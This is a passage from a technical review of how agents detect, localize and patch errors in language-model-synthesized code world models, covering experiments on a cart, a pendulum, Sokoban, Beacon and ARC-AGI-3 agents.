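Errors are easier to establish in code than in a neural network, once the agent has recorded a transition that the error affects. A correct program reproduces every recorded transition of a deterministic environment exactly, so any mismatch means that something is wrong. A small mismatch is only weak evidence of a fault in a network whose predictions are always off by a few thousandths. Code keeps some of this advantage when measurements are noisy. Aguilar Martín added random noise to the cart's observations, with the wall at 4, and let programs pass if the noise could explain their errors. With noise of up to 0.1, no additional programs that lacked the wall passed, but with noise of up to 1, 32 of 200 did.

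A program also has separate branches that a person or a tool can examine, though people may still miss the error. Correcting one branch can leave the others unaffected. Adding the two missing lines about the wall leaves every other prediction of the cart program unchanged, whereas adding four data points changed all the predictions of the linear regression. Retraining a neural network may also change predictions beyond the ones being corrected.

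Code gives less warning than a neural model of an error the agent hasn't yet encountered. If a program is missing a branch for a case with a sharp boundary, its predictions for nearby cases show no sign of the gap, and its wrong predictions look as certain as its correct ones. A neural model's predictions may become unstable where its training data run out, and a planner can treat that instability as a reason to avoid the region. How often this would have caught an error that goes unnoticed in a program is unknown, because the direct comparison used a network with only eight hidden units, and the studies of large neural models didn't include synthesized programs.

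## Finding the error by reading, tracing and targeted testing

A person can read a code world model, which isn't possible in any useful sense with the weights of a neural network. Reading can expose a wrong line, but if the program omits a rule, every line in it may be correct. A reader will notice the omission only if they know something about the environment that the program leaves out.

### Wrong lines and missing rules

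Reading caught one error that two automatic checks had missed. Aguilar Martín's pendulum has a hard stop at 1.4 radians on one side and swings freely on the other. Claude Sonnet wrote a program for it that passed the acceptance test with a perfect score. The program handled the real stop correctly and then continued:

```python
elif th2 < -th_max:
    th2 = -th_max
    om2 = 0.0
```

Here `th2` is the predicted angle, `om2` is the predicted angular velocity and `th_max` is 1.4. The lines add a second stop at −1.4 radians, which doesn't exist. The acceptance test missed it because none of the sampled runs swung that far. An automatic probe for the real stop also found no fault, because it tests only states where the real stop acts. Aguilar Martín found the invented stop by reading the code.

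The reader still had to know the pendulum, because a matching pair of stops looks natural and nothing in those three lines suggests a mistake. Claude wrote the same pair from another sample, but that sample included swings past −1.4, so the program failed the test.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini wrote the four other pendulum programs with invented stops. Aguilar Martín found them by comparing each program with the true simulator on a dense grid of states and actions. Each of the four was wrong at 131 to 280 grid points. Only one of them failed a test on 40 fresh random runs, and the other three also matched the true pendulum on 100 further runs. Checking on a grid is more reliable than reading the code, but it requires a simulator that can start from any state, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables.

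Some wrong lines of code look odd even to someone who doesn't know the rule. In one program for the cart, the wall at position 4 stops the cart only if it lands within 0.15 of the wall at a speed of 2.5 or less, so a faster cart goes straight through. Aguilar Martín explains such lines as attempts to fit the few contacts in the sample, which were slow and close to the wall. The acceptance test had already rejected this program, so reading it only explained a known failure.

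The cart program with no wall at all contains nothing of this kind for a reader to find. Its few equations of motion are all correct. To find the omission, the reader needs a list of what the program ought to contain. In the chess-like game, Aguilar Martín could check for the piece-count rule by looking for a branch that compares pieces at the move limit, but only because the rule was already known. Written rules can serve as the list if they are complete. In these experiments they were incomplete and the program matched them, so comparing the two would not have revealed the omission.

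### How reliable readers are

One small comparison suggests that careful reading of short programs works well. Aguilar Martín read 76 programs that language models had written for the patch field and recorded the shape each one gave the sticky region. A script then ran every program on a grid of states and classified it by its behaviour. Reading found 38 programs that used a straight boundary where the true one is a circle, and the script found 39. For programs that used a disc, the counts were 9 and 8. The counts differ because some programs contained a circular formula but their behaviour didn't form a disc over the area tested.

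The reader in that comparison had designed the patch field and knew the right answer. Reading the code also showed the causes of errors, which a test score can't reveal. In a follow-up with more detailed instructions, 36 of 40 programs used the craft's current position to decide whether to freeze it, when the true rule depends on where it is about to land.

Language models are less dependable as readers. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) describes a test in which models decide whether a program violates a stated property, such as always terminating. Of 1,217 wrong answers, 1,069 missed a real violation and 148 were false alarms. The most common failure (44%) was not considering the particular inputs that trigger the violation. The next most common (27%) was describing the bug correctly and then arguing that it didn't matter. These percentages are approximate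 because Claude Opus 4.7 categorized the answers and the researchers read only a sample themselves.

These figures describe only the wrong answers and don't give an error rate. The tendency towards approval is still a concern for anyone who uses a language model to review a world model. Each question also named the property to check, which made the task easier than looking for an omitted rule, where the reviewer has to think of the rule first.

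Nobody seems to have measured how well people find faults in synthesized world models, or how this changes as the programs get longer. Aguilar Martín estimates that a synthesized program is roughly a kilobyte, or a few dozen lines. Finding faults in a program that short is weak evidence that people could find them in one of several thousand lines, where the effect of one line may depend on a variable that another function changed.

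### Tracing a failed plan

A failed plan tells the reader where to start. The agent records the real states as it acts, so it can compare them with the program's predictions afterwards:

```python
def first_mismatch(states, actions):
    for i, action in enumerate(actions):
        predicted = apply_action(states[i], action)
        if predicted != states[i + 1]:
            return i, predicted
    return None
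```

The list `states` contains the observed states, beginning with the starting position. Each prediction starts from an observed state, so an error at one step doesn't carry over to the next.

When the agent carries out the false Sokoban solution, the function returns the second step (`i = 1`), where the boxes merge in the program but nothing moves in the real game. The third step has the same starting state and action as the second, so it adds no information.

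The next job is to list which lines of `apply_action` ran at the failing step and compare them with a step that the program predicted correctly:

| Line | First step (correct) | Second step (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| `if ahead in WALLS` | False | False |
| `if ahead in boxes` | False | True |
| `if beyond in WALLS` | Didn't run | False |
| `boxes = (boxes - {ahead}) \| {beyond}` | Didn't run | Ran |
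| `return (ahead, boxes)` | Ran | Ran |

The check for a wall beyond the box and the line that moves the box ran only at the failing step, so they are the most likely places for the error. The error is in the wall check.

The comparison works this well because the only correct step so far was a plain walk. Suppose the agent had also pushed a single box onto an empty square and the program had predicted the result correctly. That push runs the same lines as the failed one, with the same true and false results, so no line stands out any more. The difference is now in the data, since the square `beyond` holds a box in the failed push and is empty in the successful one. The program never checks for this, so the trace leads to the right place but doesn't supply the missing condition, which anyone who knows Sokoban will see immediately.

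Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, give a reason to concentrate on the first failure. Their language models write plans directly, without a code world model, and often break the rules of the puzzle. A correct simulator runs each plan up to the first action that the rules forbid. That action has no defined result, so anything that goes wrong afterwards may only be a consequence of it. Kumar and Cohen therefore add the right answer for that one step to the model's instructions and ignore the rest of the plan.

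On an 8×8 grid with two rooms, corrections collected from 60 training problems raised the share of plans that broke no rules from 40% to 89%. Complete worked solutions helped much less. Only 21% of plans were valid with 20,000 characters of worked solutions in the prompt, compared with about 2,000 characters of corrections. Kumar and Cohen also cite earlier work in which language models often couldn't locate an error in a chain of reasoning but could correct it once it was pointed out. This supports letting a script find the failing step and asking the language model only to correct it. However, Kumar and Cohen's simulator always had the right answer, while an agent with a code world model has only the real environment's response to the actions it happened to take.

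### Where tracing fails

When the program has no code for a rule, every line in the trace may be correct. In the maze example, the agent walks into the locked door, and the trace lists the lines that find the target square, check it for a wall and move the agent. These lines are all correct, and they also ran at every successful step. Similarly, when the cart hits the wall, the trace lists only the ordinary equations of motion. The agent still learns the state and action at which the prediction failed, which is evidence about the missing rule even though it doesn't identify a faulty line.

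Delayed effects can make the trace point to the wrong step. Suppose stepping on a switch at step 3 closes a gate at step 20, and the recorded state doesn't include the timer. Every prediction matches until the gate closes. The trace then lists the lines that ran at step 20, even though the missing timer started at step 3.

When a game hides information, a program can be wrong without mispredicting any transition, which leaves no failed transition to trace. Aguilar Martín changed tic-tac-toe so that neither player can see the centre square, even after someone has played there. A language model wrote one program from the full rules and another from a description that didn't say which square was hidden. Both programs predicted every sampled transition correctly. The first also scored 100% on observations and on the set of possible positions, but the second got the observation right in only 2%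 of cases and the set of possible positions right in only 18%.

The second program passed because a recorded transition contains only a full state, an action and a result, with nothing about what each player can see. The functions for observations and hidden states therefore need their own tests, and replaying a lost game through `apply_action` will never reveal errors in them.

An error sometimes originates in the instructions given to the language model that wrote the program. In three games, synthesized functions for inferring hidden states crashed with a Python error reporting that a list was not callable. Aguilar Martín at first blamed the model, but the instructions had caused the error. They specified a function with a parameter named `observation`, and the next sentence described how its result should relate to calls of another function, also named `observation`. Inside the new function,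 that name referred to a list, so calling it caused the crash. The error message correctly identified the line that crashed, but rewriting that line without changing the instructions would have left the next program open to the same crash.

### When no prediction has failed

Tracing starts from a wrong prediction, but an error that makes the planner avoid an action may never produce one. TheoryCoder, the agent in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, has a second signal for detecting some of these errors.

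Its first signal of an error is a mismatch between predicted and actual transitions, which it sends to the language model. Each recorded step is labeled with the high-level action it belonged to. In Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player pushes words around to change the rules, a label might be "form_rule rock is flag". The label helps the language model guess which part of the program to change.

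The second signal is that the planner can't find a sequence of moves in the synthesized program that achieves the high-level action. The program may forbid a move that the real game allows, or it may lack an effect that the plan depends on. No prediction has failed yet, so TheoryCoder looks for a failure by trying the high-level actions whose preconditions hold at the start of the game. For example, a household robot that starts in the kitchen would try cooking various foods, but not folding clothes if that required being in the bedroom. TheoryCoder then sends any mismatches with the program's predictions to the language model.

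This would sometimes catch the invented Sokoban rule that a box touching a wall can't move. If every solution to a puzzle requires pushing a box that touches a wall, the search finds no plan and TheoryCoder starts to explore. The earlier puzzle had an eleven-move solution without such a push, so neither signal would have appeared.

A failed search can also mean that the planner ran out of time. TheoryCoder uses the same faulty program to work out the individual moves for each exploratory trial, so if the program wrongly rules out the only route to an informative state, the agent may not get there. Part of the agent's knowledge of what should be possible also comes from people, who wrote the high-level actions, their preconditions and the checks for success.

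The published results for Sokoban don't test either signal. TheoryCoder called the language model only once, on the first of five levels, so the first draft of the program was good enough. The same happened in Push Boulders, a game about clearing a path through poisons.

### Beacon, where random tests saw nothing

Beacon is the small game in which a faulty hidden-state function passed every random check and the planner relying on it then lost every game. Each of two players receives a secret type, 0 or 1, and sees only their own. They take turns choosing 0 or 1. A player of type t who has already made k safe moves must now play

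(k + t) mod 2

so a player of type 0 plays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and a player of type 1 plays 1, 0, 1, 0. Any other move loses at once. After both players have made T safe moves, each guesses the other's type. A player who guesses right beats one who guesses wrong, and otherwise the game is a draw.

One safe move is enough to reveal a player's type. If the opponent plays a after k safe moves, their type must be (a − k) mod 2. Two players with correct programs therefore always survive, guess right and draw.

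The faulty program has a hand-written error in `infer_states`, the function that works out the opponent's type. The function is correct until the final round, when it returns the opposite type. A planner that relies on it plays every safe move and then guesses wrong, while its opponent guesses right. There are only four combinations of types and two seats, so Aguilar Martín could check all eight cases and prove that the faulty program always loses. In the version with T = 8, it lost all 1,200 test games, and two correct programs drew all 1,200 of theirs.

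Random players hardly ever reach the final round. Each random move is safe with probability one half, and reaching that round takes 2T safe moves, so the probability is (1/2)²ᵀ, or one game in 65,536 for T = 8. The faulty function passed 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games. That is about four checks per game, because most random games end within a few moves.

The next table applies the formula for expected harm to shorter and longer versions of the game. The loss is the drop in win rate, counting a draw as half a win, so a program can lose at most 0.5.

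| Safe moves per player (T) | Random games that reach the final round | Chance that 2,000 random games all miss it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39% | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.024% | 61% | 0.307 |
| 8 | 0.0015% | 97% | 0.485 |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 99.8% | 0.499 |

Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a tree-search planner that used the true rules and the correct hidden-state function. This planner always survives, so its game reached the final round. The test now made 8,190 checks, found four mismatches and rejected the program. It would take about 196,000 random games to have a 95% chance of reaching the final round even once.

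A second method searched the true game's tree without a planner, always expanding the deepest unfinished position first. At each position, it compared the faulty function with the correct one for both players. It reached the final round after 17 positions and 34 checks, and stopped with two mismatches.

Beacon suits this search unusually well because every unsafe move ends the game, so only one branch continues at each turn and the deepest path leads straight to the error. In most games, several moves are playable at every turn, and the number of unfinished positions can grow exponentially. A search that stops at a limit without finding an error doesn't rule out errors in the positions it didn't reach.

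### Testing the planner's own states

The trusted planner needs the true rules, enough skill to reach the important states, and correct answers to compare with the program's. All three were available in Beacon because Aguilar Martín wrote the game. An agent with the same resources could often plan with the true rules and would not need the synthesized program. The check makes more sense if the true simulator is available but too slow to plan with. Recorded games by skilled people could also replace the trusted planner, and in some card games the players show their hands at the end, which provides correct answers about the hidden cards.

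Tests based on a trusted planner's runs can also miss an exploit, because a good planner may never reach the situations where the bug matters. In the cart example, the planner with the true model never touches the wall, so a program that omits the wall would pass a test made up of that planner's runs. A single run of the planner that uses the faulty program would expose the error.

An invented rule, by contrast, stays hidden when the planner obeys it. The planner whose program has the false rule about boxes and walls avoids the forbidden push, so all its predictions come true. A planner with the true rules makes that push on its way to the nine-move solution, and comparing the faulty program's prediction for that step with the real result exposes the invented rule. A test meant to catch both kinds of error should therefore include runs from both planners.

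It can also check states that a planner simulates but never visits. On the cart, the trusted planner's candidates always include a steady push to the right, which its search rejects because the push ends at the wall. Running the faulty program on the same simulated steps would reveal the missing wall, even though the trusted planner never goes there. This requires a simulator that can compute what happens from any state. If the true environment is a physical machine, a simulated state can be checked only by putting the machine in that state.

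Runs by a trusted planner also support a guarantee about competent play that random games couldn't give. Suppose that each of N test games comes from the trusted planner with probability λ and from random players otherwise. If a program written before the test passes every game, then with confidence 1 − δ its errors come up in at most

ln(1/δ) / (λN)

of the trusted planner's games. For Leduc poker, 8,000 test games split evenly between the two sources give a limit of 0.075% at 95% confidence. Random games alone gave no useful limit for a skilled player. The new limit holds only for the trusted planner's own games. A planner that a faulty program has led elsewhere may meet errors far more often.

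The pass mark also affects whether a test catches an error. In the chess-like game, Aguilar Martín added games between competent players to the test of a program that lacked the piece-count rule. About two of the added transitions involved the rule, and the program's score fell from 100% to 99.96%. A test that requires a perfect score rejects this program, but one with a 99% threshold would accept it, and the program would keep misjudging how games end when the rule applies.

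### Search, invariants and proof

Software engineers have other ways of choosing tests and of deciding whether an answer is wrong. They differ mainly in what they take as the source of truth:

| Method | What it takes as true | Use on code world models |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample-guided synthesis | A specification that a verifier can check | Common, but with recorded transitions in place of the verifier |
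| Falsification | The true simulator, run from chosen inputs | The search in Beacon, on a hand-written function |
| Property-based testing | Declared properties of a correct program | OpenWorld |
| Coverage-guided testing | Recorded transitions or declared properties | Suggested, but not built |
| Formal proof | Rules written in formal logic | None in the projects described here |

In counterexample-guided synthesis, a learner proposes a program and a verifier either proves that it meets a specification or returns an input on which it fails. After a failure, the learner tries again. Aguilar Martín points out that agents with code world models already run this loop, with the language model as learner and a random sample in place of the verifier. A complete verifier would find a counterexample if one existed, but a program that passes on a random sample may still fail on many inputs outside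 it.

In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), a language model writes a heuristic, a function that estimates how promising each state is for a planner. The check stops at the first state where the heuristic breaks a required property, and the language model receives that state, its estimated value, and the values of the states that can follow it. This counterexample is more informative than an overall score, which would show only that the heuristic was poor. However, the planning domain's rules are known in advance here, while an agent writing a code world model is trying to discover them.

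Falsification is a directed search for an input that makes a system fail, which for a world model means an input on which the program and the true environment disagree. Aguilar Martín suggests test generators that try to travel as far as possible towards a boundary, or that use the written description to set up situations in which a particular rule applies. Neither exists yet for these programs. Even a very simple version of the first would work on the cart, because one run of steady pushes to the right reaches the wall at position 8. Two-thirds of the 40-run random tests missed that wall. Someone still has to decide to explore distance, and doing so wouldn't have helped with the piece-count rule, which depends on the length of the game.

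Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks that the program's outputs satisfy properties that any correct program's outputs would have, so it doesn't need a true simulator to compare against. In Sokoban, for example, the number of boxes never changes, and the faulty program breaks this property as soon as two boxes merge. Because the test runs only the program, it can cover thousands of simulated games before the agent makes a real move. In the example puzzle, a hundred random three-move plans would almost certainly expose the error.

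OpenWorld, the framework in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, uses such properties in its acceptance test. A person declares invariants that must hold in every state. The framework runs each new program on test cases and rejects it if it crashes or breaks an invariant. A second language model can then review the program against the written rules. In the experiments, each of these checks raised accuracy on a separate set of test questions by 0.24, compared with accepting programs unchecked.

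Invariants rule out impossible states, but a wrong rule can produce possible ones. When a weak language model wrote the programs, OpenWorld accepted every one, and none was correct in all its branches. In the maze example, an agent that walks through a locked door ends up on an ordinary square. In the chess-like game, a draw at move 100 is legal in some positions, so a program that returns a draw in the wrong position breaks no general property. The invariant "the position never exceeds 8" would catch the cart's missing wall, but only someone who already knew about the wall could write it.

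Coverage-guided testing tracks which branches of the program have run and favours inputs that reach new ones. Aguilar Martín mentions it as an option available only because the model is code, but hasn't implemented it. It should work well for some invented rules, such as Claude's second pendulum stop. The branch for that stop never ran during the acceptance test, so a coverage report would have listed it as untested, and a reader could have checked three lines instead of the whole program. The report would miss the invented stop if the program handled both sides with a single condition such as `if abs(th2) >= 1.4`, because contact with the real stop also runs that branch.

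Coverage doesn't detect missing code. Four moves are enough to run every line of the faulty Sokoban function and make each of its conditions both true and false: walking onto an empty square, walking into a wall, pushing a box onto an empty square and pushing a box against a wall. None of them pushes one box into another, so the tests would reach 100% coverage without exposing the error.

Formal proof can cover every possible input. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to guide its search for functions that meet logical specifications. Two automated reasoning programs, ACL2s and Z3, look for counterexamples to each draft. One configuration solved 30 of 32 benchmark problems, compared with 22 for the best version without a language model and none for the language model alone. The tool proved that every solution from its best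 configuration was correct. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a language model writes a general plan for a family of planning problems, together with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean that the plan is complete.

A code world model usually has neither a specification for each function, as in the first project, nor a planning domain already written in Lean, as in the second. An agent given an environment's complete rules in that form might be able to turn them directly into a simulator. A partial specification is easier to get and still useful. For example, a solver trying to prove that `apply_action` never changes the number of boxes could instead find a counterexample, such as a position where the player is about to push two boxes in a row. But a proof covers only the properties that someone has stated. A proof that the agent in the maze program never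 enters a wall would not reveal that the program has no rule for doors.

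## Patching the program after a failure

The agent learns one new fact from the failed Sokoban plan: nothing moves when the player stands left of two adjacent boxes and pushes right. The synthesizer has to patch the program with a rule that fits this fact, but many rules do. The three conditions below could each replace the faulty check `beyond in WALLS`. Squares are given as (row, column), counting from zero.

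| New condition for a blocked push | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `beyond in WALLS or beyond in boxes` | A box can't enter a square that holds another box |
| `beyond in WALLS or (action == "right" and beyond in boxes)` | The same, but only for pushes to the right |
| `beyond in WALLS or beyond == (2, 4)` | A box can't enter square (2, 4) |

All three reproduce every recorded step. With any of them, breadth-first search finds a nine-move solution to the puzzle that also works in the real game, so the agent has no reason to suspect the two narrow patches. Suppose the next level is the mirror image:

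```
#######
#     #
#.$$ @#
# .   #
#######
```

With either narrow patch, the search returns "left, left, left". The boxes still merge in the program, and the plan fails. If the synthesizer then adds "left" to the condition, the planner can find the same gap on levels where the boxes are stacked vertically. The patch for square (2, 4) also forbids legal pushes onto that square when it is empty. The planner will avoid those pushes, so no failed prediction will reveal the mistake.

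*Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity. If every wall seen so far is in column 7, "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both fit the history, so replaying it doesn't show which rule is right. Their agent prefers concise rules, which often helps. That preference wouldn't settle the Sokoban case, because `beyond == (2, 4)` is about as short as `beyond in boxes`. A person picks the right one because they know how boxes behave.

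### Three missing rules compared

Aguilar Martín tested whether language models pick the right one too. In each experiment, the description left out a rule that applied to some cases in the data, and GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 mini had to write a program that matched the data.

| Missing rule | Data showing the rule | Programs with the exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| Piece count at the move limit (chess-like game) | Up to 54 real or 120 constructed transitions | None |
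| Wall or stop (cart and pendulum) | Contacts in 40 random runs | 105 of 111 |
| Round or square sticky region (patch field) | Contacts in 40 random runs | 0 of 156 |

The results may differ because a single failure reveals much more about some rules than others. When the cart hits the wall, the error message gives the correct next state as `[8.0, 0.0]`, which is nearly the whole rule. The models usually responded with `if x2 >= 8.0: return [8.0, 0.0]`. Four of the six exceptions were the pendulum programs with an invented second stop, each written from a sample with only one contact, and the other two were narrow patches.

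In the chess-like game, the program returned a draw when the actual result was a win, and the model has to infer that the number of pieces explains the difference. On the patch field, a contact shows only that the craft did not move, so the model cannot determine the region's centre or size from a single contact.

Other models did worse on the walls and stops, although the tests were small. Qwen3-Coder found the exact rule in none of four samples that showed it, and Claude Sonnet found it in two of four.

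### Examples against a written rule

For the chess-like game, Aguilar Martín tried several ways of supplying examples, with one synthesis run per model in each condition. The win rates come from 30 or 40 games against a planner with the true rules. Where two figures are separated by a slash, the first is for GPT-5.4 mini and the second for GPT-5.4.

| What the model received | Transitions involving the rule | Accuracy | Has the rule | Win rate |
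|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0 | 100% | No | 0.28 |
| Games between competent players | About 2 | 99.96% | No | 0.28 |
| Games played with its own programs, added over three rounds | 3 to 11 | 99.4–99.7%, with one round at 0% | No | 0.28–0.42 |
| Real positions chosen to show the rule | 54 | 95.9% / 95.9% | No | 0.35 / 0.42 |
| Constructed positions that can't arise in play | 120 | 91.6% / 0.4% | No | 0.35 / 0.05 |
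| Complete written rules and 120 targeted examples | 120 | 100% | Yes | 0.53 |

An even match would give a win rate of 0.50. The win rates are too noisy to rank the conditions, since 0.28 over 40 games has a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.43. It is clearer which programs contain the rule, because Aguilar Martín could check the code. Only the one written from complete rules did, and it needed no revision.

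A larger experiment had the same result. Aguilar Martín had the two models write 120 programs from samples of 40, 120 or 200 random games, with new games at each revision. All 120 programs lacked the rule, although a sample of 200 games has a 99.4% chance of including an example of it.

However, the models had hardly seen the rule in readable form. The error messages were cut off before the expected result, and the examples in the prompt came from the first 30 moves, long before the move limit. Aguilar Martín corrected the messages and reran one setting. All 12 new programs still lacked the rule, and nine of them were wrong only about positions that the rule decides. The rerun used random games, so the faulty messages may still have affected the runs with chosen examples.

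### What the controls isolate

On the patch field, Aguilar Martín varied how much of the rule the description included. When the description stated the whole rule, both models wrote exact programs on the first attempt, so they can express a circular region in code. When it gave the shape and the centres but not the radius, GPT-5.4 worked out the exact radius in all 20 cases. One program included the comment "radius inferred from the provided transitions".

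When the description gave only the shape, GPT-5.4 failed in all 20 cases. The least-squares circle fit located the nearer region in 12 of the same samples, so the data in at least those 12 were enough to locate it. The model could write the rule and find one missing number, but it failed when it had to find both the region's location and its size.

The contacts in those samples spanned a median of 111° of the circle. Aguilar Martín then moved the starting positions so that the contacts spanned about 185°. The circle fit now succeeded on all 20 samples, but GPT-5.4 still succeeded on none.

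Other changes also failed to produce a single exact rule. Aguilar Martín replaced the circle with a square, in case curved edges were the problem. Another version provided four times as many examples and three times as many revisions. A further version also told the models that the rule depends on where the craft is about to land. Aguilar Martín also tried letting the craft come to rest inside the region, which produced eleven times as much evidence about the region.

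The 156 failures come from only 20 distinct sets of random runs, so the chance of success on a new set could be as high as 17%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

The set-up also made the task harder than necessary. The first prompt normally showed 30 of the sample's 3,200 transitions, and the models had no tool for fitting a curve. Each revision request contained the current program and its failures but no record of earlier attempts. On one cart sample, Claude wrote walls at both 8 and −8, removed both, put both back and removed them again before it wrote the single correct wall. Aguilar Martín notes that the experiments can't separate the effects of the set-up from a weakness in the models.

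*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes a loop that keeps a record of past counterexamples. A language model writes regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. It receives its earlier reasoning along with the new counterexamples, and each new pattern must correctly classify every counterexample found so far.

### Patches that fit only the observed contacts

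One program for the patch field froze the craft only if its landing position met this condition:

```python
2.01 <= x2 < 2.17 and -0.23 <= y2 <= 0.03
```

The true region is a disc of radius 1 centred on (3, 0). The rectangle encloses the contacts in the program's own sample, and its area is just over 1% of the disc's. A planner using this program could choose a path just outside the rectangle, because the program predicts free flight through the rest of the disc. This program came from the version in which the models were told about landing positions. In that version, half of the 40 programs defined regions no larger than a point on Aguilar Martín's test grid.

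The acceptance test rejects such a patch if the same sample includes another contact that the patch doesn't cover, as happened with both narrow patches for the cart's wall. If the patch covers every contact in its own sample, only new runs can show that it is too narrow. Four programs from the landing-position version passed on their own 40 runs, but all four failed on a fresh set of 40.

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds this second check into the repair loop. The system writes Python models of text environments, such as mazes and household tasks, from recorded play. After a failed prediction, it gives a language model the 16 highest-priority errors, and the language model writes a new version of the program. The system accepts that version only if it makes fewer or less serious errors on a separate set of recordings. This should stop most patches that memorize the failures,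 but it can't test a patch for a rule that never comes up in those recordings.

### Repairs that break something else

Adding `or beyond in boxes` changes the Sokoban program's predictions only for pushes into a second box. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* presents this kind of local edit as a major advantage of programs, because an agent can change one part after a few observations, which is hard to do with a neural network. But in the systems of Aguilar Martín and of Bai and colleagues, the language model returns the whole program after each failure, so it can also change parts that were already correct.

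With the constructed chess positions, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 0.4%, and its program won 5% of its games. Aguilar Martín attributes the drop to the model trying to fit transitions that can't occur in play and damaging rules it had previously got right. This was a single run, and GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell only to 91.6%. Targeted examples did no harm when the model had the complete written rules, so the problem seems to arise when it has to invent an explanation for the examples.

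Repairs based on real experience can also make a program worse. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that writes programs for unfamiliar puzzle games and checks each revision by replaying its entire history through it. When they removed this check for comparison, one revision in a game about mirrors improved predictions on the current level but reduced agreement with the full history from 97.7% to 65.2%. On the ten hardest games, removing the check lowered the average score from 72.9 to 62.3.

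Retraining a neural model always carries this risk. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) addresses the tendency of robot world models to predict success for actions that fail. Its repair method, CureWM, trains the model on failures confirmed by running the actions. The results were better when the training data also kept successful runs from the same demonstrations. Making the model predict failure more often doesn't repair it, because it still has to tell good plans from bad ones. The Sokoban patch that forbids every push onto square (2, 4) has a similar fault, but anyone reading the code can see the overly broad rule and delete it.

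### Results from later models

Agents built on newer models can find unstated rules. The evidence comes mainly from ARC-AGI-3, a suite of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It scores agents out of 100 by comparing how many actions they take with how many people take when playing for the first time.

Zeng and colleagues' agent cleared all 25 public games with Claude Fable 5 and scored 99.2, while the same model scored 58.7 with ordinary coding tools. On DiG-bench, another set of games with hidden rules, their agent solved all 21 public games with GPT-6 Astra, which solved 19 without the agent's tools.

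Zhao and colleagues' agent also cleared every level of the 25 games, with 44% as many actions as humans took. After a wrong prediction, it revises a rulebook written in plain English, then translates the rulebook into code. It accepts the new code only if the code reproduces the recorded history exactly and the language model judges that it follows the rulebook. Writing the rule in words first pushes the agent to generalize, but it can still write a rule as narrow as "a box stops at column 7".

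*Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes an agent that uses Claude Opus 5 and scored 99.9. The agent still withdrew 143 of the 742 pieces of executable knowledge it recorded across the games, about a fifth, while revising its models.

These results show that language models can do more than translate rules they are given, contrary to Aguilar Martín's summary of the chess experiments. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from the models, because the newer agents also choose their own experiments and can run code, which Aguilar Martín's synthesizers couldn't do. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.4 with ordinary coding tools and 86.1 in Zeng and colleagues' agent, so tools clearly matter.

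A high score also doesn't require a perfect program. In the mirror game, the final program written by Zeng and colleagues' agent still disagreed with 0.4% of the agent's history. The puzzle games don't test whether an agent can find a region's position and size from scattered contacts, which is the particular difficulty of the patch field. An agent that can run a circle fit might do this easily, but these experiments don't show whether it would think to run one.

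### What makes code easier to patch

Once an agent knows the right rule, it can easily patch the code by adding a line or two, leaving the rest alone and replaying the recorded history to check that nothing else has changed. But the ease of editing doesn't help it find the rule. GPT-5.4 needed a written statement of the piece-count rule, and on the patch field it needed someone to supply the regions' centres, or perhaps a tool for fitting circles.

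In Sokoban, one experiment could reject both narrow patches. The failed plan leaves the player just left of the two boxes. From there, the agent can walk around them with "up, right, right, right, down" and push left. The general patch predicts that nothing will move, while both narrow patches predict that the boxes will merge. The agent would learn which prediction is right in six moves, rather than on a later level, but only if it had considered more than one explanation for the first failure.

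## Guards that change how the agent plans and acts

The agent can patch an error only after finding it. Until then, it can limit the damage by changing how it searches for plans or carries them out.

### Checking each step

The simplest guard compares every real step with the program's prediction and abandons the plan when the two differ:

```python
for action in plan:
    predicted = apply_action(state, action)
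    state = carry_out(action)           # in the true environment
    if predicted != state:
        break                           # drop the rest of the plan
```

Zeng and colleagues' agent, Schema, uses a loop like this in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. The language model decides how many actions to commit to, and the surrounding software carries them out one at a time, without calling the language model again as long as the predictions match what happens. At the first mismatch, the software discards the remaining actions and returns the unexpected transition to the language model, which can revise the program, change the plan or investigate.

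The check adds very little work when the program is right. In MazeBench, a puzzle world with 256 rooms, the agent planned a 38-action route across ice and completed it without a mismatch. A mismatch creates more work, because the language model then has to find out what went wrong. The agent in *OPINE-World*, which also checks its learned rules during execution, spent 174 hours writing and rewriting programs across its full benchmark runs.

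The check helps most when the first wrong prediction comes well before the damage. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the player has limited energy and can refill it at yellow stations that each work only once. Zeng and colleagues ran a version of their agent without the check. Its program treated the stations as reusable, and the agent committed to 43 actions that included a return to a used station. The first action exposed the mistake, because the program predicted that the station would still be there and the game showed bare floor. The agent carried out the other 42 actions anyway and ran out of energy.

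In other cases the warning comes too late to help much. The false Sokoban plan has three moves, and the mismatch appears at the second. The cart's program predicts correctly until the cart reaches the wall, so no mismatch appears before then.

### How much of Schema's score comes from the check

Schema scored 99.2 with Claude Fable 5 on the 25 public games. To see what each component contributed, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games:

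| Version of the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| Doesn't replay its history through revised programs | 62.3 |
| Has no search tools | 59.2 |
| Describes the game in prose instead of code | 58.8 |
| Doesn't check steps during execution | 52.4 |

Removing the step check lowered the score by 20.5 points, more than any other change. The losses can't be added together, because the components depend on each other. Without a program, for example, there are no exact predictions to check.

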